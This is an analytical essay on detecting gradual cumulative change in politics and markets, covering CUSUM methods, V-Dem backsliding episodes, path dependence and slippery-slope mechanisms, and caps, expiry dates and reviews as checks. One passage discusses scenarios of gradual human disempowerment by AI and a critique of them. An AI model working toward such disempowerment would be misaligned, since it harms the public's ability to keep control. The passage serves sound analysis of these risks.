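A more sophisticated formula than Page's would not help much. The mathematician Gary Lorden proposed judging a method by its average delay in the worst case, for a given rate of false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on Lorden's work, describes his proof that Page's method comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by that standard. Both proofs assume that the assessor knows what normal readings look like and how large the shift will be.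 Even then, detecting a shift faster requires accepting more false alarms or taking better or more frequent readings.

Prior suspicion can also speed up detection. Engineers who have just repaired a machine sometimes start the running total at half the threshold instead of zero, in case the repair failed. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while false alarms come every 430 readings instead of every 465. An assessor could do the same after a remedy meant to stop a build-up. The advantage fades if the trouble starts much later, because by then the total will usually have drifted back to zero.

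### Why ten readings may be too many in politics

The agency's contracts provide ten readings in ten months, but a yearly democracy score takes ten years to provide as many. In that time a government may have fought two or three elections under rules it wrote and appointed most of the senior judges. Lowering the threshold to 2.85 would shorten the average delay to about six years. But an observer who applied that threshold to 179 countries would get almost two false alarms a year even if there was no sustained change in any of them.

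In practice there would probably be more false alarms, because the calculations assume that each reading is independent of the last. Political scores aren't, since most of the same laws, judges and officials are still there a year later. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings shortens the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This requires a long record from a stable period, which a twenty-year-old democracy doesn't have. If the assessor uses years in which the build-up was already under way, the decline becomes part of the baseline.

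The CUSUM is therefore most useful for frequently counted events, such as uncompetitive contracts or court orders that officials ignore. For yearly scores, political scientists use a simpler test of whether the total change has become too large to dismiss.

### A rule for declining democracies

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to score specific features of its politics, usually with at least five experts to a question. It combines their answers into indexes that run from 0 to 1. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, use one of these, the Electoral Democracy Index, to find periods of sustained change in either direction. A decline counts as an episode if it begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and reaches a total of at least 0.10. It continues until one of three things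 happens:

- Five years pass without another yearly fall of at least 0.01.
- The score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year.
- The score rises by 0.10 or more in total over five years.

The episode ends in the last year with a fall of at least 0.01 before that happened. In *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020) explain that they allow five years because most countries hold elections about that often. Here is the rule applied to an invented country.

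| Year | Score | Change | Total fall since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.75 | +0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | +0.01 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.73 | +0.03 | 0.07 |

The fall in year 1 opens a possible episode. The pause in year 3 and the small recovery in year 5 don't close it. In year 7 the total decline passes 0.10, so it counts as an episode starting in year 1. The rise in year 9 ends the episode, with year 7 as its last year. If the score had risen by 0.03 in year 7 instead of falling, the decline would have stopped at 0.08 and the dataset would not include it.

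The rule is good for describing past declines but slower to warn of current ones. In year 5, the dataset would have shown no episode for this country, although the finished version shows one running since year 1. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democracy Report 2026* that counts for recent years may rise for this reason, as the count for 2021 already has. Turkey is a real example of how early the start date can be. The dataset dates its decline from 2007 and its democratic breakdown to 2014, while the crackdown on the Gezi Park protests, which Maerz and colleagues call a clear sign of the trend, came in 2013.

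The episode rule can also miss a large decline if a government is patient. A score that fell by 0.009 every year would never open an episode, even after losing 0.18 over twenty years. A government could also let the score fall by 0.09 and recover by 0.03 three times, which would lose the same 0.18 without any of the falls counting as an episode. Real scores rarely move this regularly, but comparing the current score with a fixed baseline would catch both cases. Trying other thresholds also helps, as *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes* (2021) recommends to researchers who use a 10% limit.

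Scores also stop falling when a ruler has little power left to take, so the end of an episode isn't necessarily good news. Nord and colleagues list Russia and Turkey among the countries whose declines "finished" because a stable autocracy was in place.

### How often a declining democracy breaks down

The dataset covers 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019. Of the 656 with a known outcome, 32% ended in a regime transition, with 145 changing from autocracy to democracy and 65 from democracy to autocracy. This is not the chance that a declining democracy will break down, because most of the 680 episodes did not involve a declining democracy. In 427 of them a country moved towards democracy, and in another 157 an autocracy became harsher.

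Only 96 episodes were declines in democracies. Maerz and colleagues know the outcome of 84, and 65 of those (77%) ended in breakdown. They count a breakdown when a country fell below minimum democratic standards and then abolished multiparty elections, held an election under the new autocratic conditions, or stayed below the standard for five years. Even if democracy had survived in all 12 undecided episodes, the breakdown rate would have been 68%.

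The 77% applies only to declines that have already reached 0.10. The invented country does not enter that group until year 7, and we can't use the dataset to count the democracies that lost 0.04 and recovered. The group also includes episodes with coups, which would not look acceptable as single steps. Since 1946, more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown have included at least one coup. For a slow decline under an elected government, 77% is a reason for alarm but not a forecast, and a breakdown may later be reversed.

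### Expert scores and countable facts

If the experts as a group have become stricter, scores will fall even where nothing has changed, and both the CUSUM and the episode rule will show a sustained decline. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for individual experts who are unusually harsh or lenient. But Little and Meng write in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the model assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time, and they suspect that growing media coverage of threatened democracies has made experts gloomier.

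To check, Little and Meng looked for facts that don't depend much on judgment. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have fallen slightly, if anything. Leaders reached term limits 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to evade them 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. More journalists have been jailed since about 2000, but fewer have been murdered since about 2008. Little and Meng conclude that the evidence doesn't justify claims of a global democratic decline over the previous decade, though they accept that particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have declined.

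Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, defend the expert scores in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They note that V-Dem's experts mostly answer narrow questions, such as how much violence there was around an election, so general pessimism would have to distort many separate answers to skew the scores. Their tests found no evidence that the experts have grown more pessimistic. They also argue that elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civic groups, and that counts of election results largely miss this. Among the more democratic countries, the correlation between Little and Meng's index and V-Dem's is only 0.16, so the two measure different things.

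Their most useful result for judging sequences comes from comparing different time spans. Yearly changes in the V-Dem scores show no obvious global trend, but between 2012 and 2022 scores clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in only 11. The uncertainty around a single score can easily hide a yearly fall of 0.02, but ten such falls add up to 0.20. This is a good argument against judging year by year. It doesn't rule out bias, because a slow rise in the experts' strictness would add up in the same way. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter together. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who score recent years to also score selected earlier dates, going back to 1900, which should make their standards steadier.

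In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng observe that none of their critics disputes the finding on electoral competition. They argue that the tests for pessimism don't check for the bias they proposed, a shift that all experts share. They also ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened so many rights. The two sides' trend lines are closer than the argument suggests, since the expert scores show only a modest decline. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), which uses observable facts to predict the established indexes, falls between the two positions. It finds a decline that is at most modest on average, and that starts later and is milder than some of those indexes suggest.

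Little and Meng's question is hard for anyone who claims a worldwide decline. It is less of a problem for a claim about one country, because a government can spend years taking over courts and broadcasters before an election puts its power at risk, so election results may be the last measure to change. Still, if a supposed capture has had no effect on anything countable after several elections, an assessor should start to doubt it.

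As with the education ministry's decisions, it helps to compare with cases where no capture is suspected. If scores fell equally in similar countries, the experts' standards may have changed. Subtracting the shared fall would remove that bias, but it would also hide a real decline that affected all the countries, so it makes sense to report the result with and without the subtraction.

### Two summaries of the same data

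In March 2026, Nord and colleagues reported that democracy for the average citizen of the world was back to its 1978 level and that 44 countries were in an episode of decline. In a statement on the same version of the dataset, V-Dem's Steering Committee wrote that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, although more had declined than improved. Nord and colleagues' report carries a disclaimer that its views are not the committee's official position.

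The two statements are compatible. Besides the 44 countries in decline, 18 were becoming more democratic, which leaves 117 of 179, about two-thirds, in neither kind of episode. The "average citizen" figure also weights countries by population. Suppose one of ten countries holds half the population and its score falls by 0.30 while the other scores don't change. The country average drops by 0.03 and the population-weighted average by 0.15. In the V-Dem data, the country average is back only to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak, whereas the weighted average has fallen by 30% since 2003. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted figure because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. That is reasonable as long as readers don't take the figure to describe the typical country.

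In 2024 Little and Meng cited another scholar's remark that the global drop was well within V-Dem's margin of error. But according to the 2026 report, the fall in the country average has been statistically significant since 2020. This answers the objection about random error, but the margin of error doesn't account for any bias the experts share.

The recent decline in the United States was so abrupt that there is little question of whether small changes add up. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks on the executive and the rule of law to the electoral measures, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, far below the 2024 estimate. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The largest drops were on specific matters, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive, while scores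 for freedom of association and the right to vote changed far less or not at all. Shared pessimism among American experts could have exaggerated the fall, but it would probably have lowered those scores too.

The Electoral Democracy Index, which the episode rule uses, fell by less, from 0.84 to 0.74. Experts score many of its components only in election years, so those parts of the 2025 figure still rely on the 2024 elections. An assessor who watched only that index would have to wait for the next election to learn whether the conduct of elections had also changed.

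## Testing whether earlier steps make later ones harder to refuse

Suppose a city buys street cameras, later starts keeping the recordings, and finally adds face recognition. The trajectory's clear direction doesn't show that any step led to the next. Refusing the cameras might have prevented face recognition if having them made it cheap enough to win a vote. But if fear of crime had already persuaded most voters to want all three, refusing the cameras would probably only have delayed the rest.

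The record of steps may not distinguish these explanations, however long it is. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each red draw makes another more likely, so the chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of three heads in a row is also 1/4 for a bent coin with an unknown bias, if every bias from 0 to 100% heads is equally likely, even though the coin's tosses don't affect one another. Every possible series of results is exactly as likely with the coin as with the urn, so no statistical test of the results can tell them apart.

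Intervening in a sequence would show whether its earlier steps affect later ones. Adding ten red balls to the urn would change later draws, whereas placing the coin heads up ten times would not change later tosses. An assessor can rarely intervene in a government or a market, but can look for steps that passed or failed by accident and find out exactly what an early step changed.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

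*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Here is a version with small numbers. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A by 5 units and half prefer B by 5, and each past adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. The table shows the choice facing a user who prefers B, when B already has ten adopters.

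| A's lead | Value of A to this user | Value of B to this user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | B |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | B |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | B (a tie, so preference decides) |
| 6 | 16 | 15 | A |

Once A leads by 6, even users who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. From an even start, one technology gains a lead of 6 after 36 users on average, and each is equally likely to win. If a few extra users who prefer A happen to arrive early and give it a lead of 3, its chance of winning rises to 75%.

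The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome grows with A's lead. When A leads by 6, a subsidy of 2 units is enough to win back the users who prefer B. When A leads by 50, it takes more than 45 units. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in, and that expectations about what others will choose can make it worse.

The winner can also be the inferior technology. Suppose each user who chooses B adds 2 units to its value, while each user who chooses A still adds only 1 to A's. If the first six users all happen to prefer A, a 1 in 64 chance, the next user who prefers B finds A worth 6 and B worth 5. Everyone then chooses A. After a hundred users, A is worth 100 or 105 to the next user, depending on which technology they prefer, but if everyone had chosen B, B would be worth at least 200.

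An assessor can learn the most from people in this model who prefer B but choose A. Before lock-in, A's lead grows only because more people who like A happen to arrive, so a run of A choices is not evidence of feedback. If 90% of users liked A better and past adopters had no effect on their choices, A would hold about 90% of the market and the other 10% would keep choosing B. An official who opposed a supplier's first contract but approved the fifth, while still disliking the supplier, is therefore worth interviewing.

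### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) made famous among economists in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices bought machines that typists could operate. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, say David argued that the layout was less efficient than alternatives, such as the 1936 Dvorak keyboard, and survived through path dependence. They consider both claims misconceptions. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) complained that newspapers and academic journals commonly reported the story as fact.

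The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In 1995 they also distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- *First-degree*: early events decide the outcome, but nobody loses by it. This is the case if A and B improve equally fast and A wins.
- *Second-degree*: the outcome proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
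- *Third-degree*: people could have known which option was better and had a feasible way to get it, but still ended up with the worse one.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider only third-degree path dependence a real economic failure, and they think markets make it rare. The numbers above illustrate why. A company that owned the faster-improving technology B could pay the first three users 6, 4 and 2 units to adopt it, even if all three preferred A. The fourth user would then value B at 6 and A at 5, so the company could stop paying. It would have spent 12 units to secure a market worth far more.

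Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, ran a laboratory test of the standard prediction that a market can settle on either of two platforms, even the worse one. According to HKUST (2010), where Hossain worked, eighty participants played in groups of four and repeatedly chose between two platforms. One platform, usually the inferior one, had a monopoly for the first third of the market's life. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes their result that no group got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty repetitions. When the better platform arrived late and charged more, it took longer to catch up but still reached 90% of the market after four periods.

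These results are good evidence that a head start alone doesn't trap people. But four players can coordinate far more easily than a hundred towns. The players also chose again every period and, unlike the UK's cloud customers, had no staff to retrain or stored data to move. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about markets where leaving is expensive or where nobody can tell which option is better.

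The experiment also doesn't test for capture. Every market in it tipped to a single platform, the better one, but this doesn't show that anyone could still contest that platform's position, because a supplier can be the best available and still become impossible to refuse.

### Why politics may be harder to reverse

Pierson lists four sources of increasing returns, which he takes from Arthur's work on technology. Setting up a technology is expensive, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people choose the option they expect to prevail. All four also apply to institutions. A new court system requires buildings, trained lawyers and years of case law, and once people have arranged their contracts around it, they have reason to keep it.

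Politics also lacks some of the correctives that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on. Nobody can patent a better constitution and recover the investment from its users. Voters find it hard to tell which of many decisions caused a bad result, and politicians may leave office before a reform produces benefits. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who in 1981 saw little point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Constitutions are also deliberately hard to change, partly so that today's winners can bind their successors.

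The mechanism most relevant to gradual capture is using authority to gain more of it. A party that can rewrite electoral or appointment rules may use a narrow victory to make the next one easier. As its advantage grows, opponents may stop contesting decisions when they expect to lose, so open conflict can decline even as power becomes less balanced.

Persistence alone is weak evidence that earlier steps made later ones harder to refuse. Pierson cites research on American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that share for single-gender groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years. Pierson attributes such persistence to self-reinforcement, but people may also have kept joining because they still wanted what the associations offered, without earlier enrollment making later enrollment more likely.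 Pierson acknowledges that theories of self-reinforcement are hard to test because they involve many variables and often only a few cases.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, adds that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. Constraints can also make it matter. If a department spends its whole budget on one supplier's system, it can't fund an alternative, even if the system becomes no more useful with time. Page also distinguishes processes in which the past affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long run. In early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office, so each outcome depended on who had held the seat before, but over the years each eligible man held it about equally often. An assessor who finds that one step influenced the next still has to check whether the influence accumulated.

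Evaluators can check whether refusal gets harder by recording what it would have required at each step in votes, money and time. Suppose parliament could have stopped the first step with an ordinary vote, but stopping the fifth would have meant replacing a database that every hospital now uses. Refusal has then become harder. If the fifth step would have been as easy to stop as the first, something other than increased difficulty of refusal explains why it was approved.

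### How one decision leads to another

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines how supporting a decision you like can make others more likely to later adopt one you oppose. The first decision doesn't always lead to the second. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the face recognition supporters to get plain cameras, then with the camera opponents to block face recognition. Volokh describes five main mechanisms that can make this defence fail.

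The first decision may *lower the cost* of the next. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want only plain ones and 60% want face recognition too. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails, but a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, so all 60% who want it vote yes. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about something they oppose.

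A decision may also *change attitudes*, because people who lack time to study an issue treat the law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the tracking of dialled telephone numbers. When Congress debated similar tracking on the internet 22 years later, most people argued about whether the two were alike, and few questioned whether the telephone tracking was right.

*Tolerance of small changes* works without persuading anyone. Voters have little time for a minor proposal, reporters have little interest in the sixth step of a series, and people who object to every step risk looking like extremists. A committed minority can get a series of steps adopted that most voters would have rejected if they had been proposed together.

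A decision can shift political power by changing the size or influence of the groups that vote on the next one. In Volokh's example, half the voters own guns. 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so 52.5% of all voters oppose it. If a law makes guns harder to buy and the share of owners falls to 40%, opposition drops to 47%, even though the views within each group are unchanged.

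Finally, a victory can create *political momentum*. Legislators don't know exactly how strong a campaign is, so they judge its strength partly by its last win. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady gun-control bill in 1991, supporters declared that the National Rifle Association had lost its hold on Congress. A legislator who believed them had less reason to fear voting for the next restriction.

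| Mechanism | Evidence that it is at work |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | People who once refused on grounds of expense now accept, while those who refused on principle still refuse |
| Changed attitudes | The same people, asked before and after, become more favourable to the later step, especially if they had no firm view |
| Tolerance of small changes | People accept each step but reject the whole package when someone offers it to them, and coverage falls with each step |
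| Shifted power | Views within each group stay the same, but the groups' sizes, voting rights or funding change |
| Momentum | Legislators revise their estimate of a campaign's strength after a win, and revise it back after a defeat |

Surveys that follow the same people over time are especially useful here, because total support could rise if cameras got cheaper, people changed their minds or different people voted.

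Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Registration probably made confiscation easier, but Volokh accepts that nobody can be sure it helped cause it. He calls for statistical, historical and psychological research on all these mechanisms. He also warns that fear of a later step can lead people to reject a first step that would have done good.

### The order in which institutions weaken

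If capturing one institution makes the next easier to capture, we might expect declining democracies to follow a common order. In *How Autocratization Unfolds*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2025) looked for one by comparing 31 features of accountability in pairs across 63 episodes of decline between 1900 and 2022. Checks on the government from state institutions, such as courts and legislatures, usually weakened first, followed by checks from the media and civil society, and then elections. In the most recent wave of declines, the media and civil society tended to weaken later than in earlier periods.

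This order could arise because each step makes the next easier, since a government that controls the courts can restrict newspapers with less fear of losing a case. But a government with a fixed plan could also produce it by starting with the targets voters care about least, even if no success helped the next. Measurement could contribute too, since V-Dem can't update many of its election scores until the next election.

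The order was also very similar whether democracy broke down or survived. The order alone therefore gives little indication of whether a country whose courts and press have weakened will lose free elections or recover. To show that weaker courts helped to silence the press, an assessor would need evidence such as restrictions that the old judges had blocked and the new ones allowed.

### Resistance and reversal

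A step can also provoke opposition that makes the next one easier to refuse. Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in them society slides towards disaster while people look on. Past resistance to new technology suggests that people would organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 over demands that included rules on the use of AI.

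People may react to a technology before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people react to expectations of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently across countries because of the EU's employment protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the lighter American rules.

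This criticism is only partly fair to the scenarios. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as institutions come to need people less. Employers still needed the labour of the weavers and screenwriters, so those protests can't test that claim. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order.

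Jedlička's argument is stronger for the years before people lose that leverage. Workers who can still stop production may win laws or contracts that slow their replacement, and voters may remove a government before it secures its position. Even a long series of political steps can be reversed, as Hungary's was in 2026. Jedlička doesn't specify under what conditions resistance would succeed, so the paper widens the range of plausible futures without showing which is most likely.

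Arthur's model helps make the disagreement precise. Suppose each adopter still adds 1 unit to a technology's usefulness but provokes opposition that takes away 0.4. The net gain is 0.6, so lock-in still happens, but it requires a lead of 9 instead of 6 and takes 81 users on average instead of 36. If each adopter provoked opposition worth 1 unit or more, lock-in would never happen. If opposition weakened as adoption grew, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, early resistance would be a poor guide to what came later.

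An assessor can check directly whether earlier steps have weakened people's ability to refuse later ones. If a strike stopped 90% of a firm's output five years ago and would stop only 30% today, workers have lost leverage, even if they are angrier and better organised. The written rule for deciding which steps to include should also cover strikes, court defeats, repeals and cancelled contracts.

### Telling a chain from a common cause or a coincidence

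Steps in the same direction may form a causal chain, share a common cause, or be unrelated. These questions help tell these cases apart.

| Question | Causal chain | Common cause | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the later step have passed without the earlier one? | No, or much less easily | Yes, as long as the common cause was present | Yes |
| Why did people who had refused the later step accept it? | The earlier step changed its cost, their views or their power | Something else changed, such as a rise in crime | Their reasons have nothing in common with those for the earlier step |
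| What happened where the earlier step failed by accident? | The later step was rarer | It was about as common | It was about as common |
| What happened after the suspected common cause disappeared? | Steps continued | Steps stopped or slowed | No consistent change |
| How often did comparable steps go the other way? | Less often as the sequence went on | Rarely while the cause lasted | About as often |

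Real sequences can mix these patterns. A war may lead a government to take emergency powers, and having those powers may then help it keep them when the war ends. Some links between steps may be causal and others not, so an assessor should answer the questions for each link.

Cases where an early step failed by chance are often the most useful evidence. Suppose towns vote on whether to install street cameras, and the proposal narrowly passes in 20 towns and narrowly fails in 20 others. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, including their fear of crime. Five years later, 12 of the towns that voted yes use face recognition, compared with 3 that voted no but bought cameras later. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times, so the early vote probably made a difference. If the numbers were 12 and 11, a common cause would better explain why towns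 adopted face recognition.

There may be no similar country to compare with a national government, but an early step taken for unrelated reasons can still help test whether it made later ones harder to refuse. Page summarises research on American health insurance, which found that wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits. Many firms began to provide health cover, workers came to expect it, and the health system grew around employers. The controls were not a health policy, so they are unlikely to have come from an existing wish for employer insurance.

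When even that kind of event is missing, the assessor has to trace how the earlier step affected the later one within the case itself. Suppose a government replaces the judges of its constitutional court and then passes a law restricting broadcasters. If the old court had struck down a similar law and the new one upholds it, the first step very probably made the second possible. If the court never had the power to review broadcasting laws, replacing the judges can't have helped in that way, even if the timing looks suspicious.

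## Deciding what to do about the next step

An assessor who has found a real build-up still has to recommend whether the next step should go ahead, go ahead with conditions or stop. Judging each proposal afresh brings back the weaknesses of per-step review, because whoever wants the step can always show that it is small. A rule is harder to argue away if people agree on it before anyone knows whose proposal it will stop. The rule can limit total change or exit time, make powers expire, or require more proof as the sequence grows, outside review, or the reversal of an old step before a new one.

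### Caps on total change

A cap limits how far a sequence may move from its baseline. It is easy to check, and splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't help anyone avoid it. For example, under a long-standing UK takeover rule, a buyer whose stake reaches 30% of a company's votes must offer to buy everyone else's shares, normally for at least the highest price it paid in the previous year. The equivalent rule from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, applies to stakes acquired "whether by a series of transactions over a period of time or not". Hong Kong lowered its threshold from 35% to 30%.

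The UK rule allows the purchase that crosses the threshold, but gives the other shareholders a chance to sell at a fair price before one owner's control is complete. A cap on a supplier or a ministry could likewise trigger a duty to protect the people affected instead of an automatic refusal.

The simplest way to avoid the rule is to stop just below its threshold. If shareholders with 60% of the votes take part in a meeting, a stake of 29.9% is almost half of the votes cast, which may be enough to control the company without making an offer. A buyer can also try to spread its purchases among allies, so the Takeover Panel counts together the stakes of people who cooperate to obtain or consolidate control. The Panel's *Instrument 2022/6B* (2022), which amended the UK code, covers cooperation under any understanding, even an informal one.

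A third route is to buy a company that already owns a large stake in the real target. One of the UK code's tests used to be whether gaining control of that target was a significant purpose of the deal. The Takeover Panel's *Miscellaneous Code amendments* (2021) proposed dropping that test and, except in unusual cases, considering only how significant the stake was relative to the company that held it. The advantage, as with Australia's merger thresholds, is that nobody has to prove intent.

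The UK limit has stayed at 30%, but the Panel has repeatedly revised what counts towards it. A cap on an agency's dependence on an AI supplier would need similar revisions, because the supplier's technology may also reach the agency through resellers and other firms' products.

Exceptions for small increases can undo a cap. *The Hong Kong Code on Takeovers and Mergers*, by the law firm Charltons, describes a 2% "creeper rule" that lets a shareholder with between 30% and 50% of a company add up to 2 percentage points in twelve months without making an offer. A shareholder that started at 30% and bought 2 points every thirteen months would reach 50% in about ten years. The UK code has no such allowance, so any purchase by a shareholder in that range normally triggers an offer.

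### Ceilings on exit time

A limit on exit time (how long it would take customers to leave a supplier) lets a popular supplier grow as long as customers keep a workable alternative. It can also stop a supplier that nobody could replace, even if its share is modest. There is little evidence on how well such limits work, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

The main weakness of ceilings on exit time is that the department that wants the next step usually estimates the exit time. If it estimates five months and the ceiling is six, few outsiders can show that the true figure is nine. The obvious safeguard is to have somebody else run an exit test. Exit time can also rise without a new proposal, for instance because trained staff retire. A ceiling that applies only to new proposals would miss this, so an agency that exceeds the ceiling should have to shorten its exit time even if there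 is no next step to refuse.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes a power or contract end unless someone renews it. This should help against drift, because continuing requires a decision. US national emergencies are a long-running test of this idea. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers, but the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

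The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents made 69 of them before 2021, and 32 of those were still in force, having been renewed in the previous twelve months. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The other 37 ended as follows, counted from the list.

| How the emergency ended | Number |
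|---|---|
| A president revoked it | 31 |
| It apparently lapsed because nobody renewed it | 5 |
| Congress passed a resolution ending it | 1 |

The deadline achieved even less than the five lapses suggest. When an emergency over Russian uranium lapsed, a new one declared a year earlier already protected the same property. In 2014, the president ended the substantive measures of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but kept the emergency itself, which was renewed again in May 2026.

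The number of national emergencies in force has kept growing. It was 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019) and 38 two years later (Federation of American Scientists, 2021). *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (The Preamble, 2025) put it at 48. This growth doesn't prove that presidents abused their powers, because most of these emergencies support sanctions, and a threat such as weapons proliferation can last for decades. But a yearly deadline does little to force a rethink when the person who holds the power can renew it alone.

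Congress was meant to check the president's emergency powers, and originally a simple majority in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled that out in 1983. If the president vetoes a resolution, Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In 2019, majorities in both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but they couldn't override his veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), members had introduced 16 such resolutions by February 2025, and only one had become law. That one ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

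South Africa had a similar experience with much shorter deadlines. Its government declared a state of disaster over COVID-19 in March 2020. By law this lapsed after three months, but a minister could extend it by a month at a time. APA News' *S/Africa extends Covid-19 state of disaster to April 15* reported an extension to April 2022, which would have been the twenty-second. The reason given was that the government needed to "continue augmenting the existing legislation". The same reason appears in the Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs' *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2021), a notice for the month to 15 June 2021, and in the minister's notice for the month to 15 August. The pandemic was real throughout, and many of the extensions may have been right, but a reason that applies to every month doesn't show why the powers were needed in a particular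 one.

A South African state of *emergency*, by contrast, needs a resolution of the National Assembly to continue beyond 21 days. An opposition party argued that the disaster law let the government create much the same situation without that safeguard. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge by six to three in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026). The majority reasoned that a state of emergency can suspend parts of the Bill of Rights, whereas a state of disaster leaves it in force and courts can still strike down rules that breach it. The minority thought the restrictions could be so far-reaching that Parliament needed the power to reject the minister's regulations. Both sides wanted checks to match the government's power under the disaster law, but disagreed about how large that power was.

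A deadline should be more effective if someone other than the person using the power decides whether to renew it. The Brennan Center has proposed that US emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, and that each later renewal also need its approval. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill with the same default, passed a House committee unanimously in 2024 but never got a floor vote. The change would let a president's opponents end an emergency by denying it a majority, instead of needing a two-thirds vote to end it.

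Even then, legislators may keep approving extensions. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared an emergency for 12 days, the longest allowed without a vote in parliament. It continued for two years. *Permanent Emergency*, a study of emergency powers in constitutional law, notes that new laws expanded the powers of police and intelligence agencies during that time. An emergency can therefore expire on schedule after some of its powers have moved into ordinary law, so an assessor should check what replaced it.

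### Reviews of the whole path

People who approved the earlier steps have a reason to defend them. Reviewers who didn't can ask whether the whole sequence still makes sense, and may find things that nobody was looking for. In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee set out to study the effects of ending the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, the only one anyone knew to be in force. The committee found that four were in force. Becky Little of History.com writes that one was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The committee also found more than 470 emergency powers scattered through federal law, and its work led to the 1976 Act, which ended all four emergencies.

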